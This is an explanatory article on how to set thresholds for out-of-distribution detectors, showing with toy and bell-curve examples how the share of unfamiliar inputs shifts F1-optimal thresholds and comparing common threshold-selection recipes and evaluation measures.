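# Setting thresholds for out-of-distribution detection when the share of unfamiliar inputs is unknown

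## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and why does it need a threshold?

An out-of-distribution detector is added to a machine-learning model to flag inputs that look unlike the model's training data, so that the surrounding system can withhold a prediction or pass the input to a person. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. For image classifiers, the task is usually narrower. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for such detectors, the task is to identify images that belong to none of the categories the classifier was trained on.

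CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including cat, dog and truck. For a classifier trained on it, a new photograph of a dog is in-distribution (ID), while a photograph of a house number is out-of-distribution (OOD) because the classifier has no class for it. The classifier will still give the house number one of its ten labels, because it has no other output, and it may do so with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that its average confidence in the digit it predicted was 91%.

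### From logits to scores

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The larger the logit, the more strongly the network favours that class. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change these probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. So softmax keeps the differences between logits and discards their overall level.

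An OOD score condenses the logits into a single number for each input. Three such scores have become standard baselines, and all three work on a finished classifier without retraining it. With signs arranged so that a higher score means a more unfamiliar input, they are:

- Maximum softmax probability, from Hendrycks and Gimpel: $S(x) = -\max_k p_k$.
- Maximum logit, from Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*: $S(x) = -\max_k z_k$.
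- Energy, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*: $S(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$. (The full formula has a temperature parameter, set to 1 here.)

To see how they differ, suppose a toy classifier with three classes receives a clear photograph of a dog, a blurred photograph of an animal that could be a cat or a dog, and an image of a house number.

| Input | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Softmax score | Maximum-logit score | Energy score |
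|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog (ID) | 2, 9, 1 | −0.999 | −9 | −9.00 |
| Cat or dog (ID) | 8, 8, 1 | −0.500 | −8 | −8.69 |
| House number (OOD) | −3, 4, −4 | −0.999 | −4 | −4.00 |

Each logit of the house number is exactly 5 below the corresponding logit of the clear dog, so softmax gives the two images identical probabilities. The other two scores separate them easily. Liu and colleagues show a similar case with real images, where a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number have maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

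The blurred animal shows a different weakness. It is an ordinary ID photograph, but its softmax score is the highest of the three because the classifier splits the probability between two similar classes. A classifier with hundreds or thousands of classes has many similar ones, so a low top probability may mean only that the exact class is hard to determine. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the maximum logit for this reason.

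Taking logarithms of the softmax formula connects the three scores: $\log \max_k p_k = \max_k z_k - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is the largest logit plus the energy. ID inputs tend to have a higher largest logit and a lower energy, so the two terms partly cancel. Liu and colleagues argue that this is why softmax confidence separates ID from OOD inputs less well than energy does.

### A score ranks, a threshold decides

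Each of these scores ranks inputs from familiar to unfamiliar. To turn a score into a detector, whoever deploys the system must choose a threshold $t$ and flag every input with $S(x) > t$. With the maximum-logit scores in the table, setting $t = -6$ flags only the house number, $t = -8.5$ also flags the blurred animal, and $t = -3$ flags nothing, even though the classifier, images and ranking stay the same.

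Logits and energies have no natural cut-off because they have no fixed scale. Softmax probabilities do have one, but Hendrycks and Gimpel's results count against using the same cut-off, say 80%, for every classifier. The digit classifier gave noise an average confidence of 91%, while a classifier of 100 kinds of object gave photographs of scenes an average of only 56%. A cut-off of 80% would work tolerably for the object classifier but would let much of the noise past the digit classifier.

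Newer methods also compare a score with a threshold. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) scores an input by the average gap between its largest logit and the rest, and flags the input when that gap falls below a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) starts from the maximum logit, adds whichever other logits prove useful for the particular model, and applies the same kind of rule. Older scores are also still in use. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) describes maximum softmax probability as still widely used, and uses an adjusted energy score in its own detector.

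Liu and colleagues choose $t$ using ID data so that the detector accepts a high fraction of ID inputs. Other methods also use OOD examples. However $t$ is chosen, lowering it can only add flags, and some of them may be on ID inputs.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a detector with a fixed threshold processes 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. The fraction of inputs that are OOD is the OOD share, written π, so here π = 1%. The counts might come out like this:

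| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| ID inputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The hit rate $T$ is the fraction of OOD inputs that the detector flags, here 90/100 or 90%. (Many papers call it recall, or the true positive rate.) The false-alarm rate $P$ is the fraction of ID inputs that it flags, 495/9,900 or 5%. Precision is the fraction of flagged inputs that really are OOD. The detector raised 585 flags and 90 of them were right, so precision is 15.4%. F1 combines precision and hit rate through their harmonic mean, with OOD as the positive class, the class the detector is looking for:

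$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times T}{\text{precision} + T}$$

This comes to 0.263. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two values, so a hit rate of 90% raises it only slightly.

Accuracy would be a poor substitute, because a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99% of the inputs correctly, while the detector above classifies 95% correctly. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned of this problem when they first proposed standard measures for the task.

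Now let 5,000 of the 10,000 inputs be OOD, of the same kind as before, and leave the detector alone.

| | 100 OOD inputs (π = 1%) | 5,000 OOD inputs (π = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs flagged | 90 | 4,500 |
| ID inputs flagged | 495 | 250 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 15.4% | 94.7% |
| F1 | 0.263 | 0.923 |

Precision has gone from dismal to excellent, and F1 with it, though the detector treats each individual image exactly as it did before. The hit rate involves only OOD inputs and the false-alarm rate only ID inputs, so the mix cannot touch either of them. Precision sets one group against the other. In terms of π,

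$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)P}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)P + \pi}$$

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives equivalent formulas for any binary classifier and tests the one for precision on a small example. He plotted precision against hit rate for 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, then used the formula to predict the curve for 500 positives and 5,000 negatives. The prediction agreed well with the measured curve. As π approaches zero, so does precision, unless the detector raises no false alarms.

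An F1 score is hard to interpret without the OOD share, π, so *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends plotting F1 against the class ratio instead of reporting a single value. The threshold that maximizes F1 also changes with π, which is a problem for anyone who uses F1 to tune the threshold.

The share of OOD inputs in published test sets has little to do with the share in deployment. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Zhang, Deng and Zheng, 2023) describes the standard test set as equal numbers of ID and OOD images, so π = 50%. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical benchmarks, compares ID test sets with shifted and OOD sets that are on average 3 to 59 times as large, and notes that a model in a clinic would mostly receive ID images. An operator can't observe the true share directly after deployment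 either, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, real inputs arrive without labels marking which are OOD.

### A measure with no threshold in it

Researchers mostly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, when they want to compare scores without choosing a threshold. The curve plots hit rate against false-alarm rate for every value of $t$. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input, with a tie counted as half. A perfect ranking gives 100% and guessing gives 50%.

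The toy example has two pairs to compare, the house number with each ID photograph. The maximum logit and the energy both rank the two pairs correctly, so each has an AUROC of 100%. The softmax score ties on one pair and ranks the other incorrectly, so its AUROC is 25%.

Because the AUROC always compares one OOD input with one ID input, π has no effect on it. That makes it useful for choosing between scores. Hendrycks and colleagues found almost no difference between softmax probability and maximum logit on CIFAR-10 (90.08% against 90.22%), but with a classifier of 365 kinds of scene the average rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. No score wins everywhere. Shijo and colleagues tested several networks trained on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, and the order reversed from one network to another:

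| Network | Softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 75.70% | 74.76% | 73.90% |
| MobileNetV3 | 77.64% | 83.17% | 83.61% |

The ranking itself can fail on medical images, and no threshold can fix that. Gutbrod and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 48.74% for the maximum logit on the OOD images most similar to the training data, slightly worse than guessing. One of their classifiers, trained to recognise surgical instruments, labelled some frames from an unfamiliar robotic operation as "grasper" with an average probability of 94%, compared with 79% for its grasper predictions on familiar frames.

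A good ranking isn't enough either. The maximum logit ranks the toy images perfectly, yet with a threshold of $t = -3$ it flags none of the unfamiliar ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, points out that a deployed detector works at a single threshold and raises a false alarm on every clean input that scores above it. The AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody will use and doesn't show which one to pick.

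### Which class is "positive"?

Many papers count ID rather than OOD as the positive class, so their true positive rate is the fraction of ID inputs accepted, $1 - P$, and their false positive rate is the fraction of OOD inputs accepted, $1 - T$.

The AUROC stays the same after the swap if one also flips the sign of the score, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, but the other popular measure, FPR at 95% TPR (FPR95), can change. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines FPR95 as the probability that an OOD image passes as ID when the threshold lets through 95% of ID images, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) keeps that definition. The detector in the tables above accepts exactly 95% of ID inputs and misses 10% of OOD inputs, so its FPR95 by this definition is 10%. Likewise, when Liu and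 colleagues report that energy lowered the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 51.04% to 33.01%, they mean that the detector misses about a third of the OOD images instead of about half.

*What Information Matters?* (2026), by contrast, defines FPR95 as the rate at which a detector mistakes ID inputs for OOD when the true positive rate is 95%. This is a false-alarm rate measured at a different threshold, so the two figures are not comparable.

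Some papers mix the two conventions. Liang and colleagues describe the false positive rate as the chance of mistaking an ID input for OOD, but their formula gives the chance of accepting an OOD input as ID. Gutbrod and colleagues treat OOD as positive but measure FPR@95 with 95% of ID data correctly classified. With OOD as positive, the false positive rate would then be 5% for every method. Their averages run from about 12% to 93%, so the figures must be fractions of OOD images accepted as ID.

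F1 also depends on which class is treated as positive, and the difference is large when OOD inputs are rare. For the detector with 100 OOD inputs among 10,000, the same counts give an F1 of 0.263 if OOD is the positive class and 0.974 if ID is.

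## How is the threshold usually chosen?

People deploying a detector usually start by computing the OOD score of each example in a labelled validation set that the classifier did not train on. Five methods for choosing a threshold from these scores recur in the literature, and they can produce five different thresholds from the same data.

Suppose a toy validation set has eight ID examples, scoring 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9, and three OOD examples, scoring 7, 10 and 11. The OOD share is 3/11, or 27%. The scores rank the examples well, with an AUROC of 92%, but two ID examples score above the lowest-scoring OOD example, so every threshold misclassifies at least one example.

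### Maximise F1

Practitioners usually sort the scores, try each one as the threshold $t$, compute F1 for flagging every example that scores above $t$, and keep the threshold with the highest F1. They don't need to test values between two neighbouring scores, because those values flag the same examples as the lower score.

Copying each OOD example once brings the set to six OOD examples, or an OOD share of 43%. The detector and the kinds of input stay the same. The table gives F1 before and after copying, along with the detection error that the next recipe uses.

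| $t$ | OOD flagged (of 3) | ID flagged (of 8) | F1 | F1 after copying | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 9 | 2 | 0 | **0.800** | 0.800 | 0.167 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.727 | 0.229 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 0.571 | 0.667 | 0.292 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.750 | **0.857** | **0.125** |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.188 |

The best threshold drops from 9 to 6. Before the copying, lowering the threshold from 9 to 6 added one hit and two false alarms, which lowered F1. After the copying, the same change adds two hits and two false alarms, which raises F1.

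Many papers use macro-F1, the average of the F1 with OOD as the positive class and the F1 with ID as the positive class. It is no more stable here, as the threshold it selects also moves from 9 to 6. In *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) pick the threshold with the best macro-F1 on a validation set to catch requests that a dialogue system can't handle. For one of their datasets, they made the OOD examples by relabelling some of the request types. The types they kept as ID covered at least 75% of the training sentences in one version and at least 25% in another. The OOD share therefore depended on how they built the experiment, and it could be up to about three times as large in the second version.

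Some papers still choose the threshold that maximizes an F1 score on validation data. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a study of detecting text written to hijack a language model, picks the threshold with the best validation macro-F1 and uses it on every test set. *LLC* (2021), which trains image classifiers to give each class a short binary code, includes a baseline that tunes a threshold on the top softmax probability for F1. It warns that the result varies with the ratio of in-distribution to out-of-distribution examples in the validation set.

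### Minimise the error with both classes weighted equally

The second recipe replaces F1 with the detection error, which averages the false-alarm rate and the miss rate:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}P + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - T)$$

On the toy set, this picks $t = 6$ both before and after the OOD examples are copied, because copying them changes neither $T$ nor $P$ and so can't change $E$. This result depends on the equal weights. Minimizing a plain count of mistakes would pick 9 on the original set (one mistake, against two at 6) and would leave 9 and 6 tied after copying.

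Maximising Youden's J, which is $T - P$, or balanced accuracy, which is the average of $T$ and $1 - P$, selects the same threshold as minimising $E$, because both rise exactly when $E$ falls. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) maximises balanced accuracy on pooled validation data to choose one threshold for detecting machine-written text. It keeps that threshold for all later tests, on the grounds that labels from the new domain would not be available in deployment.

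Weighting the classes equally makes the chosen threshold independent of the validation mix, but it assumes that half of all inputs are OOD, since that is the mix at which minimising $E$ minimises the number of mistakes. At $t = 6$ the toy detector flags a quarter of ID inputs, so if 100 of 10,000 deployed inputs were OOD, it would raise 2,475 false alarms to catch those 100.

### Accept a fixed fraction of ID examples

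The third recipe doesn't use the OOD examples, so copying them doesn't change the threshold. We sort the ID scores and set the threshold so that the detector accepts a chosen fraction of the ID examples, usually 95%. Eight examples are too few for 95%, so we accept seven, which gives $t = 8$.

This lets the operator choose the false-alarm rate in advance, as long as the ID inputs in deployment resemble those in the validation set. It doesn't set the hit rate. On the toy set, $t = 9$ would catch the same two OOD examples with no false alarms, but the operator couldn't know that from the ID scores alone.

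A detector whose threshold is set this way can still need OOD data to tune its other settings. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* proposes ODIN, a detector whose threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. ODIN's score also has two settings, a softmax temperature and the size of a small change made to each image, which were tuned on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset.

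### Use the mean and spread of a few OOD scores

With only a handful of OOD examples, one can summarise their scores instead of searching over thresholds. As a second baseline, *LLC* takes 50 OOD examples, computes the mean and standard deviation of their top softmax probabilities, and sets the cut-off one standard deviation above the mean. The detector flags anything less confident than that. In terms of OOD scores, where higher means more unfamiliar, the threshold is one standard deviation below the mean:

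$$t = \mu_{\text{OOD}} - \sigma_{\text{OOD}}$$

The toy OOD scores have a mean of 9.33 and a standard deviation of 1.70, so $t \approx 7.6$. Copying every example leaves both figures as they were. (With the version of the standard deviation that divides by one less than the number of examples, $t$ shifts slightly but flags the same inputs.)

*LLC* calls this threshold conservative. If OOD scores followed a bell curve, it would flag about 84% of OOD inputs. But the recipe uses no ID examples, so it doesn't limit false alarms. If the OOD examples had an average top probability of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the threshold would be 1.05. No probability exceeds 1, so the detector would flag every input.

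*DetectViT* (2026) uses similar arithmetic to detect backdoored images rather than OOD ones. Backdoored images carry a hidden trigger that makes a tampered model misbehave. The method sets thresholds at three standard deviations using 64 or 128 clean images from unrelated datasets. Those images are OOD, but they represent what the detector should accept, so in this respect the method is closer to the third recipe.

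### Let the classifier's own mistakes stand in for OOD inputs

DeVries and Taylor (2018) remarked in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* that the literature seldom addressed how to choose the threshold, and they proposed a method that needs no OOD examples. They run the classifier on held-out ID examples, divide these into correctly and incorrectly classified examples, and find the threshold that best separates the two groups, again by detection error. They then use that threshold to flag OOD inputs.

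The idea relies on Hendrycks and Gimpel's earlier observation that wrong predictions and OOD inputs both tend to have lower top probabilities than correct predictions. The ODIN experiments support the part about wrong predictions. One network correctly classified 98.5% of the ID images in the top 80% by score, but only about 82% of the rest.

DeVries and Taylor tested the recipe with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and a pool of five other image collections as the OOD data. They tried it on the softmax score and on their own score, an extra output that the network learns to use as a statement of confidence. These are the detection errors:

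| Network | Softmax, tuned on OOD | Softmax, tuned on mistakes | Learned confidence, tuned on OOD | Learned confidence, tuned on mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 11.6% | 11.8% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Wide ResNet | 12.4% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| VGG13 | 11.7% | 12.3% | 9.1% | 10.8% |

Choosing the threshold with stand-ins instead of real OOD examples worsens performance by 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points, which is a small loss for a method that needs no OOD data. It also reverses one comparison, on DenseNet, where learned confidence beats softmax if both thresholds are chosen using real OOD examples but loses if both are chosen using the classifier's mistakes.

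They called the stand-ins conservative because in every test the mistakes gave a stricter confidence cut-off than the OOD examples did. The detector then flags more inputs, so it misses fewer OOD ones but raises more false alarms. The cut-off is probably stricter because a misclassified photograph of a cat still looks more familiar to the network than an image of something else entirely. In the toy set, if the classifier got the ID examples with scores 5 and 9 wrong, the threshold that best separates mistakes from correct predictions would be 4. It flags all three OOD examples and half of the ID ones, twice as many false alarms as $t = 6$. Some of the extra flags are useful because they catch inputs that the classifier would have got wrong.

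The recipe is not guaranteed to err in this direction. It would fail for the surgical classifier that Gutbrod and colleagues studied, which was more confident in its "grasper" label on frames from an unfamiliar operation than on familiar ones. An accurate classifier also makes few errors to use as stand-ins. The networks in the table got 3% to 5% of CIFAR-10 test images wrong, so a validation set of 1,000 images would supply only about 30 to 50 misclassified images.

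A poor classifier has the opposite problem. Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, used the recipe with Youden's J to decide when to retrain a model that classifies welds. The method triggered retraining at 17 of 53 stages, and after an initial dip the model did about as well as one retrained at every stage. Their best network classified only 65% of welding cycles correctly, so about a third of familiar cycles would count as stand-ins, and many of those are probably just hard to classify.

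### The five recipes compared

| Recipe | Labelled examples needed | Depends on the validation OOD share? | Toy threshold, before and after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise F1 | ID and OOD | Yes | 9, then 6 |
| Minimise equally weighted error | ID and OOD | No | 6, then 6 |
| Accept a fixed fraction of ID | ID only | No | 8, then 8 |
| Mean and spread of OOD scores | A few OOD | No | 7.6, then 7.6 |
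| Mistakes as stand-ins | ID only, with class labels | No | 4, then 4 |

Copying examples tests only the effect of changing the OOD share. Replacing the three OOD examples with three of another kind could change the first, second and fourth thresholds even if the OOD share stayed at 27%.

### Why benchmarks hide the choice

A reader of the research literature could easily miss the need to choose a threshold. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) notes that a threshold trades misses against false alarms, and deals with this by reporting measures that don't depend on one. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) praises AUROC, the standard measure on the OpenOOD leaderboard, because it isn't biased by the choice of decision boundary. *What Information Matters?* even lists FPR95 among the measures that avoid selecting a threshold, although FPR95 is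 an error rate at a specific threshold.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, reviewed these habits and found no paper on OOD detection that left out the AUROC. They mainly object that the AUROC and the other standard measures capture how much the ID and OOD scores overlap, but not how far apart they are. A perfect AUROC shows only that at least one threshold makes no mistakes, and a slightly different threshold might make many. For measures that do use a threshold, the threshold can change from one OOD dataset to the next, because benchmarks treat each pairing of the ID data with an OOD dataset as a separate task. Operators of a deployed detector can't adjust the threshold this way, because they don't know which dataset the next input will resemble.

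Whether FPR95 has this flaw depends on which class counts as positive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of ID scores, so the same threshold applies to every OOD dataset. The first version of the *OpenOOD* (2022) benchmark counted ID as the positive class, which has the same effect. *OpenOOD v1.5* made OOD the positive class, so the threshold must catch 95% of the OOD test images and moves whenever those images change. *OOD-RL-Bench* also takes its threshold from the anomalous test scores, which an operator would not have in advance.

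Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured how much this matters for two detectors trained on CIFAR-10. Here are the results for ODIN on two OOD datasets, Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of 200 kinds of object) and house numbers:

| How the threshold is set | ID images flagged | Tiny ImageNet images missed | House numbers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each OOD dataset, so that both error rates are equal | 4.7% and 18.5% | 4.7% | 18.5% |
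| Once, to accept 95% of ID images | 5.0% | 4.3% | 50.9% |
| Once, so that both error rates are equal on a third OOD dataset (CIFAR-100) | 19.6% | 0.5% | 17.0% |

An operator can't obtain the result in the first row. With a single threshold set on in-distribution images, ODIN misses half of the house numbers. The threshold tuned on CIFAR-100 catches most of them but flags nearly four times as many in-distribution images.

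Benchmarks may still be a fair guide to which detector to use, although that choice doesn't determine where to set the threshold. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compared 20 scores in 48 settings. In 83% of the settings, the best score by a measure that covers all thresholds was also in the top group by FPR95. The top groups by FPR95 were larger, averaging 4.1 members compared with 2.5 for the other measure, which makes agreement more likely.

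To capture how far apart the ID and OOD scores lie, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed a measure called the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It requires scores between 0 and 1. Plot the false-alarm rate against the threshold, plot the miss rate against the threshold, and average the areas under the two curves. A perfect detector gets 0 and a random one gets 0.5. The first area equals the average ID score, and the second equals one minus the average OOD score, so the measure reduces to

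$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 + \bar{S}_{\text{ID}} - \bar{S}_{\text{OOD}}}{2}$$

If every ID input scored 0.55 and every OOD input 0.56, the AUROC would be 100%, but the AUTC would be 0.495, barely better than random. This is intended, because a slightly misplaced threshold would ruin such a detector. However, stretching the scores until the two groups sit at 0 and 1 lowers the AUTC to 0 without adding any information about the inputs. The proposal acknowledges this sensitivity to rescaling. It is a particular problem for logits and energies, which have no fixed range.

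There is little evidence that a lower AUTC makes the exact choice of threshold matter less. For each detector, the miss rate changed most between the two single thresholds on the OOD dataset with the worst AUTC, but that dataset also had the worst AUROC. The pattern does not hold between detectors. On Tiny ImageNet, the second detector, SNGP, had a better AUTC than ODIN (0.26 against 0.34), yet its miss rate went from 14.1% to 3.2%, while ODIN's went from 4.3% to 0.5%.

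Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also recommend the simpler practice of setting one threshold, on ID data or on a separate OOD validation set, and reporting the error rates at that threshold for every test dataset. They leave open how to choose that threshold well when nobody knows what the OOD inputs will look like.

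## Why does a threshold tuned for F1 fail when the ratio changes?

Copying the three OOD examples in the toy validation set moved the F1-optimal threshold from 9 to 6, although the detector had not changed. Lipton, Elkan and Narayanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, derived the condition that an F1-optimal threshold must satisfy. The condition depends on the OOD share π, so we can use it to work out how far the threshold should move when π changes, and how much F1 we lose if we leave it where it was.

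### The condition for the best threshold

Written as a function of the threshold $t$, the earlier formula for F1 is

$$F_1(t) = \frac{2\pi T(t)}{\pi T(t) + (1-\pi)P(t) + \pi}$$

The algebra is easier with a close relative of F1, the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi + (1-\pi)P}$$

$J$ is the number of hits divided by the number of inputs that are OOD, flagged or both. The detector with 90 hits, 10 misses and 495 false alarms has a $J$ of 90/595, or 0.151. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F\*: An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, propose $J$ as a version of F1 that is easier to interpret because it is a simple proportion. It also makes it easier to see that F1 ignores the 9,405 ID inputs that the detector correctly accepted. Hand and colleagues consider ignoring such inputs appropriate in some fields, such as fraud detection, but less appropriate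 in medical diagnosis.

$J$ rises whenever F1 rises, so the same threshold maximises both. If we lower the threshold slightly, the detector also flags a thin slice of inputs with scores near $s$. Let $f_{\text{OOD}}(s)$ and $f_{\text{ID}}(s)$ be the densities of OOD and ID scores at $s$.

- The OOD inputs in the slice turn from misses into hits. The denominator of $J$ already counted them, so they add only to the numerator, in proportion to $\pi f_{\text{OOD}}(s)$.
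- The ID inputs in the slice become false alarms. They add only to the denominator, in proportion to $(1-\pi) f_{\text{ID}}(s)$.

Adding $a$ to the top of a fraction and $b$ to the bottom raises the fraction exactly when $a/b$ is larger than the fraction itself. So the best rule flags a score when

$$\frac{f_{\text{OOD}}(s)}{f_{\text{ID}}(s)} \;\geq\; \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\, J, \qquad J = \frac{F}{2-F}$$

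where $F$ is the highest F1 attainable at that OOD share. This is Theorem 1 of Lipton and colleagues. The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the score is among OOD inputs than among ID inputs. It doesn't depend on π, but the right side does. If the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score, the rule reduces to a single threshold. If it doesn't, the best rule may flag several separate ranges of scores.

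In the toy validation set, $J$ is 2/3 at $t = 9$, both before and after the copying. Before the copying, lowering the threshold to 6 gains half a hit per false alarm, which is less than $J$, so F1 falls. After the copying, the same change gains one hit per false alarm, which is more than $J$, so F1 rises.

The condition also means that tuning for F1 allows up to $1/J$ extra false alarms for each extra hit. In conventional cost-based decision rules, the operator sets a fixed limit by deciding how bad each kind of error is. With F1, the operator doesn't choose the limit. Lipton and colleagues point out that it depends instead on the detector's performance on the whole batch. The limit is about 1.1 false alarms per extra hit when $J = 0.9$, and ten when $J = 0.1$.

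### A worked example

Suppose that ID scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that OOD scores follow the same curve shifted to mean 2. This is a fairly good detector, with an AUROC of 92%. The likelihood ratio of a score $s$ is $e^{2s-2}$, which equals 1 at the midpoint, $s = 1$, and grows about sevenfold with each further unit. Solving the condition for three OOD shares gives:

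| | π = 1/2 | π = 1/6 | π = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1-\pi)/\pi$ | 1 | 5 | 99 |
| $J$ at the best threshold | 0.731 | 0.519 | 0.191 |
| Likelihood ratio required | 0.73 | 2.59 | 18.9 |
| Best threshold | 0.84 | 1.48 | 2.47 |
| Hit rate | 88% | 70% | 32% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 6.9% | 0.7% |

As π falls, $(1-\pi)/\pi$ rises much faster than $J$ falls, so the required likelihood ratio goes up and takes the threshold with it. This is not a quirk of bell curves. The required likelihood ratio equals the largest value that

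$$\frac{T(t)}{\pi/(1-\pi) + P(t)}$$

reaches at any threshold. Making π smaller increases this quantity at every threshold where the detector catches anything, so its maximum increases as well. Whenever the likelihood ratio rises with the score, rarer OOD inputs call for a higher F1 threshold.

The next table applies each of the three thresholds at each of the three shares. The bold entries are the best F1 available at that share. (The threshold 0.84 happens to have an F1 of 0.84 at π = 1/2, which is a coincidence.)

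| Threshold | F1 at π = 1/2 | F1 at π = 1/6 | F1 at π = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | **0.84** | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| 1.48 | 0.79 | **0.68** | 0.16 |
| 2.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | **0.32** |

The loss in F1 grows with the mismatch between the validation and deployment ratios. A threshold tuned on a balanced validation set gets an F1 of 0.61 instead of 0.68 when deployed at π = 1/6. At π = 1/100, the same threshold gets only a quarter of the F1 that the detector could have achieved.

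### False alarms in one direction, misses in the other

The kind of error depends on whether OOD inputs turn out to be rarer or more common than in the validation set. These are the counts for 10,000 deployed inputs:

| OOD share in validation | OOD share in deployment | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/100 | 88 | 12 | 1,984 |
| 1/100 | 1/100 | 32 | 68 | 67 |
| 1/100 | 1/2 | 1,596 | 3,404 | 34 |
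| 1/2 | 1/2 | 4,385 | 615 | 1,002 |

If OOD inputs are rarer than in validation, the threshold is too low. In the top row, the detector catches most of the OOD inputs, but only about one in 24 flagged inputs is OOD. Someone reviewing the flags would spend nearly all their time on familiar inputs and might stop paying attention.

If OOD inputs are more common than in validation, the threshold is too high. In the third row, almost every flag is right, but the detector accepts more than two-thirds of the unfamiliar inputs. This failure is harder to notice because the operator sees the flags but not the misses. A camera system would fail this way if it were tuned where odd images were rare and then moved to a site where they are common.

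The tuned threshold is wrong here only by the standard of F1, which is higher for 32 hits with 67 false alarms than for 88 hits with 1,984 false alarms. Which result is better depends on the application, and an operator for whom each miss is a disaster might prefer the 88 hits despite the extra false alarms.

### Why calibrated probabilities don't remove the problem

It might seem safer to set the threshold on a probability than on a raw score. An OOD probability is calibrated if, among the inputs given a probability of 30%, 30% really are OOD. (This is not the softmax probability, which concerns the classifier's own classes.) For a calibrated probability $p$, the odds $p/(1-p)$ equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by $\pi/(1-\pi)$. The condition then becomes $p/(1-p) \geq J$, which simplifies to

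$$p \geq \frac{F}{2}$$

Lipton and colleagues state as a corollary of their theorem that the best cut-off for F1 on a calibrated probability never exceeds 50%, since F1 cannot exceed 1.

Both sides of the formula still depend on π, even though π no longer appears in it. In the bell-curve example, the cut-off $F/2$ falls from 42% at π = 1/2 to 34% at π = 1/6 and 16% at π = 1/100. Over the same values of π, the correct probability that an input with a score of 1.48 is OOD falls from 72% to 34% to 2.6%. A probability calibrated on a balanced validation set is therefore far too high when OOD inputs are rare.

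Updating the cut-off but not the probabilities can make matters worse. If an operator kept the probabilities from the balanced validation set and lowered the cut-off to the 16% that suits π = 1/100, the threshold on the raw score would drop from 0.84 to 0.17, although it should rise to 2.47. The detector would then flag 43% of ID inputs.

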